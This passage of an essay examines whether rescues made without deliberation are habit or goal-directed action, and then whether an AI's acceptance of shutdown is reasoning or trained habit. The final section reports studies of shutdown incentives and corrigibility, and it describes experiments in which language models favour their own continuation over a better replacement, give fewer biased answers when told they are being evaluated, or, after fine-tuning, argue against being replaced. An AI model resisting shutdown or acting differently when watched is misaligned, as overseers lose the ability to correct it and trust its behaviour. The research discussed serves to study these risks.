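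Newer methods have had some success. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game in their daily lives, and those who trained for longer became less sensitive to a loss of value. But the keenest players, who practised more and won more, tended to stay goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour, whereas the usual theory links it to habit. If that holds up, a habit may be something other than a stored value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude around half of the participants in one version and 30 percent in another. They had not yet checked whether their measure agrees with people's habits in daily life.

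Emergencies could favour either habitual or goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues suggest that habits may show only when something else occupies or weakens goal-directed control, and they cite an experiment in which stress made people less sensitive to a drop in an outcome's value. But *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews evidence that habits develop when an action no longer needs much attention, and that a surprise or a change of setting can make the action goal-directed again. A crash on the way to work is stressful, but also surprising and unfamiliar.

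### How fire officers decide

Experienced fire officers make fast decisions about other people's lives, and often their own, as part of their job. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 of them about 32 difficult incidents for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). The officers had an average of 23 years in the job. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else, and asked how the officer had chosen.

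Officers usually acted without comparing options. The researchers had expected them to compare two at a time, and thought even this a radical idea because standard theories assumed a wider comparison. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81 percent), officers recognised the situation as a familiar kind and knew what to do. At 11 points they devised something new. They compared options at only 18 (12 percent), and eight of those came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station, unlike anything the local crews had dealt with before. Officers made 132 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute.

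Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An officer sees the smoke, the building and the people at risk, and recognises the type of fire. From this he knows what to expect next and which response is typical. If the situation fits the type well, he carries out that response. If he has doubts and a little time, he imagines the response step by step, then uses it, adjusts it or drops it for the next one that comes to mind. He considers options one at a time, without comparing them.

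One rescue shows how a decision made in under a minute can still serve a goal. A rescue squad found a semi-conscious woman draped over the metal bars of a motorway sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The lieutenant first thought of the standard harness, but it fastened from the front and she was lying face down. He pictured his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger all of them. A strap had the same problem, and he could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens from behind, and sent for it. The belt was too big, and the woman slid through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

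The lieutenant's thinking was goal-directed by the standard used for rats, because he rejected two well-practised responses based on what they would lead to. He did this quickly, but he overlooked the best option, which shows that a goal-directed decision isn't always the best one.

The more common decisions, in which an officer recognised a situation and acted without imagining anything, are harder to classify. Klein and colleagues say that recognition includes the officer's goals and expectations, which suggests that the response depended on them. But a well-drilled habit would also feel like knowing what to do. In one house fire, a captain noticed that the room was unusually hot and oddly quiet, and that water wasn't having its normal effect. He suddenly ordered his men out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. The captain attributed the decision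 to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he reacted to the fire not behaving as he expected. If so, his expectations guided him even though he couldn't say how.

The figures call for caution because the officers were describing decisions from memory, in 11 cases more than three years later, and may have forgotten options they briefly considered. They rarely felt that they had made a choice, so the interviewers often had to suggest what the alternatives had been. Much of the coding rested on inference, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would code the same decision the same way. When an officer said that he had acted "automatically", they recorded the decision time as less than a minute. That figure also excluded the time he spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues acknowledge may have been the most important part of the decision.

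Two features of the study make its main finding more credible. The interviewers asked about comparisons first and turned to other explanations only when officers denied making any. They also chose unusual incidents, where comparison should have been more common than in routine work. Even so, Klein and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis, and it describes experts. Most Carnegie medallists had no experience of similar emergencies to draw on, and the crews at the pumping station, who faced a situation beyond their expertise, argued for days about what to do.

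### When the rescue loses its point

The officers' stories include several moments when a rescue seemed to lose its purpose or a better way to carry it out appeared. These moments are the closest thing to an outcome devaluation test in real emergencies.

Normal procedure at a factory full of toxic smoke was to search for people. But it was after midnight and the fire chief saw no cars or lights, so he decided almost at once not to send anyone in. He said he would have taken greater risks if there had been any sign of life. (Someone had been inside but had already escaped.) If the chief had acted out of habit, he would probably have sent the crew in to search. His decision was fast, but it still depended on whether there was anyone to save.

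During a fire at a lumberyard, someone told another captain that there was a baby in one of three threatened houses. He found two of them empty. At the third, a man told him that the baby was his and was not inside, but the captain searched the house anyway. The search could still have served its purpose, even though it looks like a response that had outlived it, because the man could have been mistaken or someone else could have been in the house. Even a small chance of finding someone inside justifies a few minutes of searching. A rescuer can seldom be sure that everyone is safe, whereas a rat with a stomach ache has no such doubts about its food.

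The captain with the "sixth sense" risked his life to look for a man who was already safe. As his men left the burning house, they shouted that a firefighter called Jack was missing. The captain had sent Jack outside for a break himself, but under pressure he forgot this and stayed behind to search. He had to jump out of a window when the floor gave way. His search was still consistent with pursuing a goal, because people pursue goals based on what they believe, and he believed that Jack was missing. The case doesn't show what he would have done if he had remembered.

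Officers also changed their methods when they saw a better one. At a car crash, firefighters shouted for the hydraulic tool that forces doors open, the standard procedure. The acting lieutenant noticed that the roof was almost severed and remembered hearing about crews that had lifted a driver out through the top. He imagined the lift at least twice, which took a few seconds, and had his squad cut the roof away. The civilians in earlier sections did similar things with even less experience. Darryn Frost went to find a weapon, and Austin Appelbee took off his life jacket.

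It is less clear what rescuers do once an attempt is hopeless. After one crew brought two dead children out of a house, the firefighters were discouraged and fought the rest of the fire with less drive. Their effort evidently depended on the hope of saving the children, since a habit of fighting fires should not have weakened once that hope was gone. But the house was still burning, so they also put less effort into work that still had some value. Klein and colleagues also note that fire officers are so set on putting fires out that they may persist too long. When one chief gave up a burning building to save the rest of the block, a subordinate objected strongly. Such persistence could come from habit, or from optimism like that of some rescuers who drown after watching another rescuer fail.

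Goals seem to explain these cases better than habits do, even though the cases come from highly drilled professionals, in whom we would most expect to find habits. The selection of cases weakens this conclusion, because Klein and colleagues asked for challenging or unusual incidents, in which routine responses were likely to fail. An officer who searched an obviously empty house out of habit would probably not have thought it worth mentioning.

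There is even less evidence about civilians. People who run to an empty car do not get medals or interviews, and those who turn back halfway because the driver has climbed out will probably never appear in any record. No study has compared what bystanders do when the victim is in danger with what they do when they know the victim is safe but the alarm continues.

Such a study could adapt the virtual fire that Patil and colleagues designed, in which a man lay trapped under a cabinet near the exit. Some participants could see him free himself and leave, while the cabinet stayed where it was and the alarm and a recorded cry for help continued. Researchers could first drill half of the participants by having them free trapped people repeatedly. If the drilled participants still stopped to lift the cabinet after seeing the man leave, and the others ran for the exit, that would be good evidence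 that training can turn rescue into a habit.

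## Whether acting without deliberation is acting for a reason

Philosophers have asked whether someone who doesn't deliberate can be acting for a reason. If a loud bang makes a woman knock over a cup, the bang caused her movement but was not her reason for it. If she knocks the cup over because a child is about to drink bleach from it, she has a reason, and we can praise her for acting on it. A rescuer who says "I just did it" could be describing either kind of event, but it would make little sense to give her a medal for the first kind.

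### Aristotle on sudden danger

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle regarded sudden danger as a better test of courage than foreseen danger. Someone who sees danger coming has time to calculate, so even if he isn't brave, he may talk himself into standing firm because he would be ashamed to run. In a sudden alarm he has no time for this, so his action must come from the character he already has. On this view, an act without deliberation can be more the person's own than a considered one, because it depends less on arguments and incentives that might have moved almost anyone.

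Aristotle also held people partly responsible for their characters, which they form by what they repeatedly do. He gave the example of a man who can't call back a stone he has thrown, though it was up to him whether to throw it. A rescuer who can't help running towards a scream may likewise deserve credit for having become that kind of person. Aristotle admitted that people fully control only the start of this process, because the gradual changes that follow are hard to notice.

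However, Aristotle knew that a sudden alarm may bring out a person's anger or experience instead of courage. He wrote that if rushing at danger without foreseeing it were enough, even hungry donkeys would be brave, since blows don't drive them from their food. Professional soldiers look brave because they can tell a false alarm from a real one, but they are the first to run when outnumbered. He thought that passion becomes courage only when "choice and motive" are added.

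Aristotle required virtuous acts to be chosen, but he also said that choice follows deliberation and that acts on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen. This makes it hard to count a rescue made without deliberation as virtuous. Finnigan (2015), in *Phronēsis in Aristotle*, presents the difficulty as three claims that seem inconsistent: virtuous acts involve practical wisdom, people can perform them without deliberating, and practical wisdom necessarily involves deliberate choice.

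One possible explanation is that the rescuer deliberated unconsciously. Finnigan finds no sign of this idea in Aristotle and doubts that unconscious deliberation would be any faster than conscious deliberation. A more promising explanation is that the rescuer deliberated long before. A committed vegetarian skims a menu without considering the meat dishes because an earlier decision has ruled them out. If earlier decisions rule out all but one option, a person sees what to do and does it without further deliberation. But Finnigan concludes that this explanation also requires more reflection than most good acts involve. People hug a grieving friend or make room in a crowded lift without ever having made a decision about such things.

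Aristotle's view that we deliberate about means and not about ends fits many rescues better. His example is a doctor, who considers how to heal a patient but not whether to. Luke Nelson, who took off his shoes and belt before he waded into a flood, may likewise have considered how to attempt the rescue but not whether to.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) proposed that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. This test doesn't depend on what went through the person's mind beforehand. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* explains that the question doesn't apply if the person didn't know she was performing the act, if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep, or if she can answer only with evidence or with a cause, such as "I was startled."

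Anscombe denied that what makes an act intentional is some extra feature present when the person acts. Philosophers sometimes set out a person's practical reasoning in steps, such as "The child is drowning, I can reach him from the bank, so I'll lie down and stretch out my arm". In her view, these steps describe how the person's purposes fit together, and the person need not have thought them before acting or while acting.

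She also accepted answers such as "I just thought I would" and "I don't know why I did it". A rescuer who says "I just did it" has therefore acted intentionally, though Singh points out that acting intentionally is not yet acting for a reason. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, objects that "no reason" rejects the question instead of answering it. If you ask someone why she is drumming her fingers and she says "no reason", she is correcting your assumption that she had one. But rescuers seldom say they had no reason, and they usually give one when asked a more specific question. Amanda Williams could say exactly why she had grabbed the attacker's wrist.

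Another of Anscombe's conditions is close to the outcome devaluation test. Someone who does one thing in order to achieve another can't also accept that it won't work. Suppose a woman is running towards a burning car, and a bystander shouts that the driver is already out. If she answers "I know" and keeps running, she isn't running in order to save him.

"Intentional" covers more actions than "goal-directed" does in learning theory. A retired lifeguard who hears a whistle and runs to an empty pool out of habit still knows that he is running. If we asked him why, he might say "Because the whistle went". Anscombe thought the line between a cause and a reason is not always sharp in such cases, and gave the example "I put it down because he told me to". So the lifeguard's run may count as intentional even though it is a habit.

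Donald Davidson replied to Anscombe in 1963 that a person's reasons are beliefs and desires that cause the act in the right way, and this has become the standard view. The two philosophers' accounts differ in how they treat Kermit Kubitz, who gave three explanations for going after a man with a knife. For Davidson, it is a question of fact which of these reasons caused him to act. Anscombe held that a motive explains how the act made sense to the person, and several motives could do that at once. Both accounts allow that Kubitz acted for a reason without deliberating.

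### Reasons that people can't name

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He sets out to do it, finds that he can't, and lies to the men who are looking for runaways. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Huck to argue that deliberation isn't what earns a person praise. In her view, as *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) describes it, people deserve praise when they respond to the features that actually make an act right. According to *Unprincipled Virtue*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Huck can do this without recognising those features as moral reasons.

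On Arpaly's view, a man who jumps into a river because a child is drowning deserves praise even if he never tells himself that he ought to. He deserves much more praise than someone who jumps in because a television crew is filming, even if that person thought about it carefully.

In 2012 Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder added a more general argument. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, people would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. So people must be able to respond to reasons in some way other than deliberation. Aristotle had similarly remarked that people who were always deliberating would have to go on to infinity. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that people can act for reasons without deliberating, and any particular rescue could still be a habit.

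Sliwa (2016) disagrees with Arpaly about praise and argues that a morally worthy act requires a concern to do what is right and knowledge that the act is right. Huck would have difficulty meeting this condition because he thinks he is doing wrong, but most rescuers meet it easily. People already know that it is right to pull a child out of a river, so they don't have to work it out at the time.

Some positions fall between these two. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, argues that acting for a reason involves treating something as a reason, and offers this as an alternative to requiring deliberation. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* proposes that someone like Huck Finn can feel the pull of a moral reason without believing that it is one. Daryl Starnes, who said he did what he felt he needed to do, may have been describing such a pull. But the feeling alone doesn't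 show that someone is responding to a good reason, since a person washing her hands for the thirtieth time that day may also feel that she needs to.

### Virtue as a skill

Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill. Once people have learned a skill, they mostly don't have to stop and work out what to do. Annas (2023) contrasts someone who forces herself to be generous and regrets it afterwards with the virtuous person, who "will just do it" because she has no unwillingness to overcome. This is different from mindless routine. In a passage quoted in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (Adams, 2015), Annas describes such an ability as habituated but "constantly informed by the way the person is thinking". An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, but she does so because the engine note has changed, and she adjusts if the road is icy.

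Nancy Snow drew on psychology to reach a similar view in 2006. She argued that virtuous acts can be automatic because a situation can activate one of a person's lasting goals without their noticing, and that goal then guides what they do. Snow (2023) adds that people can become virtuous without realising it, by repeatedly pursuing a goal and building habits that express it.

Snow and Annas use "habit" more broadly than learning theorists do. Snow's virtuous habits are automatic but depend on a goal, so they should stop when they no longer serve it. By the definitions learning theorists use in rat experiments, that makes them fast goal-directed actions rather than habits.

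*The Role of Habit and Automation in Moral Character* argues that an automatic routine a person can't give reasons for is not virtue in Aristotle's sense, because it leaves out deliberate choice. It also criticises Snow for not requiring a virtuous person to be able to justify what she does. Many rescuers could meet that requirement, because they can say afterwards what they were trying to do, though some may be making up the explanation.

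The comparison with skill has a more practical weakness in cases of rescue, because skills come from practice and hardly any medallists had practised. A kind father may be very good at noticing that a child is in trouble but have no idea how to judge a rip current. If he runs straight into the sea, his kindness may explain why he went, but he has no skill to guide him in the water. The comparison fits experienced fire officers much better.

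### One thought too many

Bernard Williams suggested that in some rescues a certain kind of deliberation would be a fault. In a 1976 essay he discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If the man's motive is that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many", because the fact that she is his wife should have been enough.

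Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) describes Troy Jollimore's view that the wife's danger should seem so important to her husband that it drives everything else from his mind. Raja Halwani says that this "sounds terrible", because her danger should motivate him without silencing all his other thoughts.

The rescuers who drowned without a float are a reason to side with Halwani, because a husband who can think only of his wife's danger may run past a lifebuoy. Bernard Williams's complaint is only about the husband's thought that he is permitted to save his wife. It doesn't apply to looking for a lifebuoy, because a man who does that is still thinking about her. Observers who give more credit to quick helpers may suspect slower ones of having a thought like the one Williams criticizes.

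Bernard Williams's example also depends on the rescuer being married to the person in danger. A man with three small children who sees a stranger drowning might reasonably ask whether he may risk leaving them without a father, and it would be harsh to call that "one thought too many."

### Kant and Korsgaard on reflection

Some philosophers think an act can respond to the right thing and still lack moral worth. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) quotes and defends Immanuel Kant's view that an act has "genuine moral worth" only if a person does it "without any inclination, simply from duty". By this standard, a rescuer who acts purely out of pity does something good, but her act has no moral worth. One reason to take the standard seriously is that pity can go wrong. A passer-by who helps whoever is screaming loudest in a knife fight may end up holding down the victim,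 while someone who cares about doing right has a reason to notice who is armed.

Kant's requirement is about motive, though, and a person can act from duty without stopping to think about it. The 2026 paper argues that even Huck acts from an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity, Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means. If such commitments can be implicit, a rescuer who acted without deliberating could also have acted from duty.

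Christine Korsgaard's requirement seems harder to meet. She argued in 1996 that a motive such as pity gives a person a reason with moral force only if she reflects on it and endorses it. Readers often took this to mean reflection at the time of the act, a standard that hardly any of the medallists in Rand and Epstein's study would meet. Finnigan reports that in her later work Korsgaard allows the endorsement to come before the act. Darryn Frost would then meet the requirement, because he had deliberately taught himself to override his fear when someone needed help.

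However, this doesn't settle whether his act was a habit. A person can endorse a response after reflection, practise it until it is automatic, and then produce it where it does no good. Someone who has never thought about courage may also run to a child because he is drowning, and stop when the child reaches the bank.

Reflection may still make people more reliable. Near the end of Twain's novel, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's game, which keeps Jim locked up for much longer than necessary. If Huck had thought it through and concluded that Jim had a right to be free, he might have refused.

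### Doubts about character

Aristotle and Annas both assume that a sudden act can express a stable character. In 2002 the philosopher John Doris argued that few people have traits stable enough to explain what they do in different situations. He relied on experiments such as one from 1973, in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who were late. In another experiment, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a woman pick up papers she had dropped, but only one of 25 who had found nothing did. If Doris is right, Amanda Williams, who stopped her car on her way to work, might have driven on had she been late.

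Defenders of character have several replies. At least one attempt to repeat the coin experiment found no effect. The late students knew that people were waiting for them, so they may have felt conflicting duties. The behaviour of average students is also weak evidence about the rare person who enters a burning car. *A Virtue Ethics Response to Implicit Bias* cites a 1995 theory by the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda that personality consists partly of stable responses to particular kinds of situation. For example, someone might reliably help when she is alone with a victim but rarely when she is in a crowd.

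Most rescuers are known for a single rescue, so none of this shows that they are reliably brave. This is a much bigger problem for Aristotle than for Anscombe or Arpaly. A man who would have walked past last week can still pull a driver out today because the driver is burning. He then acts for a reason, whether or not he has a stable character.

### What "instinct" leaves open

Most of these philosophers would agree that a rescue without deliberation need not be a reflex. Even Kant's requirement and the later form of Korsgaard's allow a person to act well without stopping to think. They disagree about what else the act needs, and a rescuer who reports acting on "instinct" tells us very little about that. Two men might jump into a river after the same child and both truthfully call it instinct, even though one jumped because the child was drowning and the other because a crowd was watching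 him.

How a rescuer acted as the situation changed is usually better evidence of his reasons than what he says about them. If an interviewer asked each of the men whether he would have jumped with nobody there to see it, the second might sincerely say yes and be wrong, because people often don't know why they acted. Steven Gallant attributed his fight with Usman Khan to instinct, but he protected Khan once Khan was defenceless, which suggests that he was responding to the danger Khan posed.

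## Whether an AI's acceptance of shutdown would be reasoning or habit

AI developers want people to be able to switch their systems off, so they try to build systems that accept shutdown. A system accepts shutdown if it does not resist being switched off or replaced, whatever the cause. A system that accepts because the person at the switch may have spotted a mistake resembles a rescuer who runs to a burning car because someone is inside. One that accepts because its training paired the word "shutdown" with a polite reply is closer to a retired lifeguard who runs when he hears a whistle. In ordinary circumstances, both systems would behave the same way.

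Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that text roughly corresponds to the time a person spends deliberating. But as with people, the amount of deliberation doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on what the shutdown would achieve.

### Why a system with a goal has a reason to stay on

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such an incentive as "not caused by a built-in instinct". It arises because a machine that is off can't achieve its objective, whatever that is. This resistance would be goal-directed, since the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee.

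Researchers disagree about how widely this argument applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a well-known mathematical version of the argument, saying that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. Neither objection applies to the coffee robot, which has only one goal. Thorstad also accepts that some current AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

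### Accepting shutdown because a person may know better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know whether an action it is considering would be good for her. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

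Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's three options are then worth

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The robot does best to wait for the human's decision because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. If she presses the off switch, the robot learns that its action would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a human who always chooses correctly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

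The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The last column of the table is for a human who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who is always right | Waiting for a human who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | +4.6 |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | +7.9 |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | +8.9 |
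| 100% | +10 | +10 | +9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human. With the fallible human, it does better to ignore her once it is more than about 95 percent sure. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would use the same calculation to ignore an adult who has noticed its mistake.

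Later work has kept this result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite danger, in which a robot is too uncertain and asks the human so often that it is of little use.

Acceptance in this game is goal-directed in a strict sense, because the robot defers to the human only for what she knows. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options, and the robot would have no reason to defer.

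### Preferences that ignore shutdown

Another approach is to design a system whose preferences give it no reason to resist shutdown, whatever it believes about the person shutting it down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone ready to detonate explosives to destroy an AI that misbehaved, and proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion. The usual method is to compensate the system for being shut down. If it expects 10 points from finishing its task and none from shutdown, it has a reason to protect itself. If it also gets 10 points when someone shuts it down, that reason disappears. But the two amounts have to be equal, because a system that gets 12 points for shutdown has a reason to provoke one.

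Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They looked for preferences that would make a system shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead defends systems whose final goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off. The main objection is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

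In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and try to cause it if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. His solution is an agent that has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, though it may prefer ten coins to five in runs of the same length.

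According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 in small grid games, where agents collect coins and can step on a button to postpone shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

Here Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 for neutrality, the maximum, and one that always postpones shutdown scores 0. The researchers defined usefulness as the share of the available coins an agent collects in a run of a given length. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness.

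Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. An ordinary agent postpones shutdown and collects ten. A neutral agent does so only half the time and averages 5.5, yet it counts as perfectly useful because it collected every coin available in each run. Thorstad compares this to someone who thinks he should not pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. How much the loss matters depends on the job. A delivery robot that won't delay shutdown to finish its round is a nuisance, but many owners would accept that in exchange for an off switch that works.

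An agent with neutral acceptance leaves the switch alone because none of its preferences depends on how long it runs. This is neither a habit nor reasoning about what shutdown would achieve. The agent would leave the switch alone even if the shutdown helped nobody, so someone who applied a devaluation test carelessly would mistake its acceptance for a habit.

Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, either because the request is a sign of danger or because the AI cares about doing what people ask. The example is less helpful for telling reasons from habits, since a dog that drops things on command may be acting out of trained habit.

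### Indifference to continuing

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that developers should remove the preference for continuing instead of restraining it. Mao's formal condition is

*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)

The states *s* and *s*′ differ only in whether the system is running. *U* is how much the system values a state, and *G* is how well that state achieves the system's goal. The system may therefore value running only for what it contributes to the goal. Mao's example is an archive system, built to preserve and expand knowledge, that would help install a better successor.

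But the coffee robot already meets this condition. It values staying on only because of the coffee, and that is enough to make it resist shutdown. Mao acknowledges this and allows that even the archive system might resist an unjustified shutdown, because it could serve its goal better by continuing to run. To prevent such reasoning in general, Mao proposes barring a system from treating its own existence as a variable in its plans. But a capable system could plan for the same thing under another name, such as "task continuity", and Mao treats this as an open problem.

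A second difficulty is that a system would have a reason to resist changes to its indifference if it valued that indifference. Mao proposes building indifference in as a fixed property, just as a thermostat is sensitive to temperature without valuing its sensitivity. It is also unclear whether such a property would survive as a system became more capable or modified itself.

Mao tested whether a model can learn to talk as if it were indifferent. After fine-tuning on 500 synthetic passages, a small Llama model used less language about its future and goals when describing itself. In one description, it wrote that "the idea of obsolescence doesn't concern me". A control model trained on passages about wanting to persist scored clearly differently. But Mao says the experiment shows only that a model can learn this style of language, and warns that a system with a hidden preference for continuing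 could sound just as calm.

### Training a disposition and explaining it

Developers mostly can't write preferences directly into today's language models, so they train the models to behave in certain ways. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company hopes this training will give its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down AI systems". Claude may object openly, but should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape.

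The document also argues for this policy. Training may have given a model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing. Accepting correction prevents a disaster if the model's values are bad, and little is lost if they are good. A model with good values that resisted correction might do no harm, but its developers would have been lucky.

As in the off-switch game, the argument for accepting shutdown depends on uncertainty. Here the model must also be uncertain about its own judgement. Its confidence doesn't justify resisting, because subtly wrong values might be what makes it confident.

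However, Anthropic says that Claude's safety should not be "contingent on Claude accepting this reasoning". It says Claude should also place "terminal value" on safety, valuing it for its own sake as well as for what it achieves. If training worked as intended, Claude would usually understand why it should accept shutdown, and would still accept it after hearing a clever argument that the reasons didn't apply.

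Even so, the policy depends on who orders the shutdown. It covers only legitimate overseers, so if someone stole the model, Claude would no longer have to support the thief's attempts to control it. Anthropic admits that its approach may be wrong, and that it may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could verify that the model was trustworthy. This is evidence of the company's aims, but experiments are needed to find out what models do.

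### Reasoning and self-interest in language models

If models accept shutdown by default, reasoning might make them less willing to. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar effect in money games. They compared models designed to reason at length with others from the same company, running each game 100 times with each model. In their version of the public goods game, a model had to contribute either all its points or none.

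| Models compared (without and with reasoning) | Contributed in the public goods game | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 50% and 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 2% | 47% and 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 49% and 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% and 93% | 41% and 32% |

Most of these differences in the public goods game are far larger than the few percentage points in dispute in the research on haste in people. But some of the paired models differ in more than whether they reason. The Claude comparison, which switched a reasoning feature on and off, found a drop in cooperation of only six points. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the game in steps, and its cooperation fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. However, one of the steps in the example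 they print was to "ensure self-interest", which is not a neutral way to prompt reasoning.

All of these models are now old, and none of the games involved shutdown. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, came closer by asking models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model answered twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when playing that role, and replacing it when playing the replacement.

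Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40 percent of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. A model that chose at random would score 25 percent, but it would also argue against its own role just as often, which Migliarini and colleagues found to be extremely rare.

In the role of the old system, models often cited the cost or risk of switching, which the scenario had not mentioned. In the role of the replacement, they dismissed the same costs. So the reasons they gave can't have determined their answers. When Migliarini and colleagues asked the same models to judge as outsiders, their verdicts consistently matched those they gave as the replacement, and in the most biased models the answers given as the old system stood out. If the models had only been arguing for the role they were given, both roles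 should have distorted their answers.

In this test, more reasoning usually reduced the bias. One model's rate fell from 69.8 percent with little reasoning to 37.9 percent with a lot, and another's fell from 85.6 to 41.6 percent when its reasoning was switched on. DeepSeek's reasoning models were an exception, scoring slightly higher than its non-reasoning one. This seems to contradict Li and Shirado, but models that reason may follow the numbers they are given more closely, which would explain both results. In the money games the numbers favoured keeping the points, and in the replacement scenarios they favoured the new system.

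Less reassuringly, reasoning may help models recognise when they are being tested. When the instructions included "This is an evaluation", one reasoning model's rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, while its non-reasoning counterpart's rate hardly changed.

### What fine-tuning can instil

Training can also make a model argue against its own shutdown. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. They tested it in 36 simulated conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one, the model worked at a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available and mentioned its experience of earlier problems.

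De la Fuente and Conmy wanted to know whether a behaviour spreads further when the training texts explain it. The version of the texts with the most explicit reasons for the model to continue produced the strongest self-preserving talk. But the comparison version also recommended continuing and gave practical reasons for it, so the experiment did not compare giving reasons with giving none.

De la Fuente and Conmy made a cleaner comparison with a trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. A model trained only on boxed answers to maths questions boxed 10.3 percent of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 percent. An irrelevant statement that the question was one of a larger set also raised it, to 62.5 percent, and they can't explain why. Training with reasons can therefore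 spread a behaviour partly through something other than the content of the reasons. If a model accepts shutdown in many settings after such training, the reasons it learned may not be the cause.

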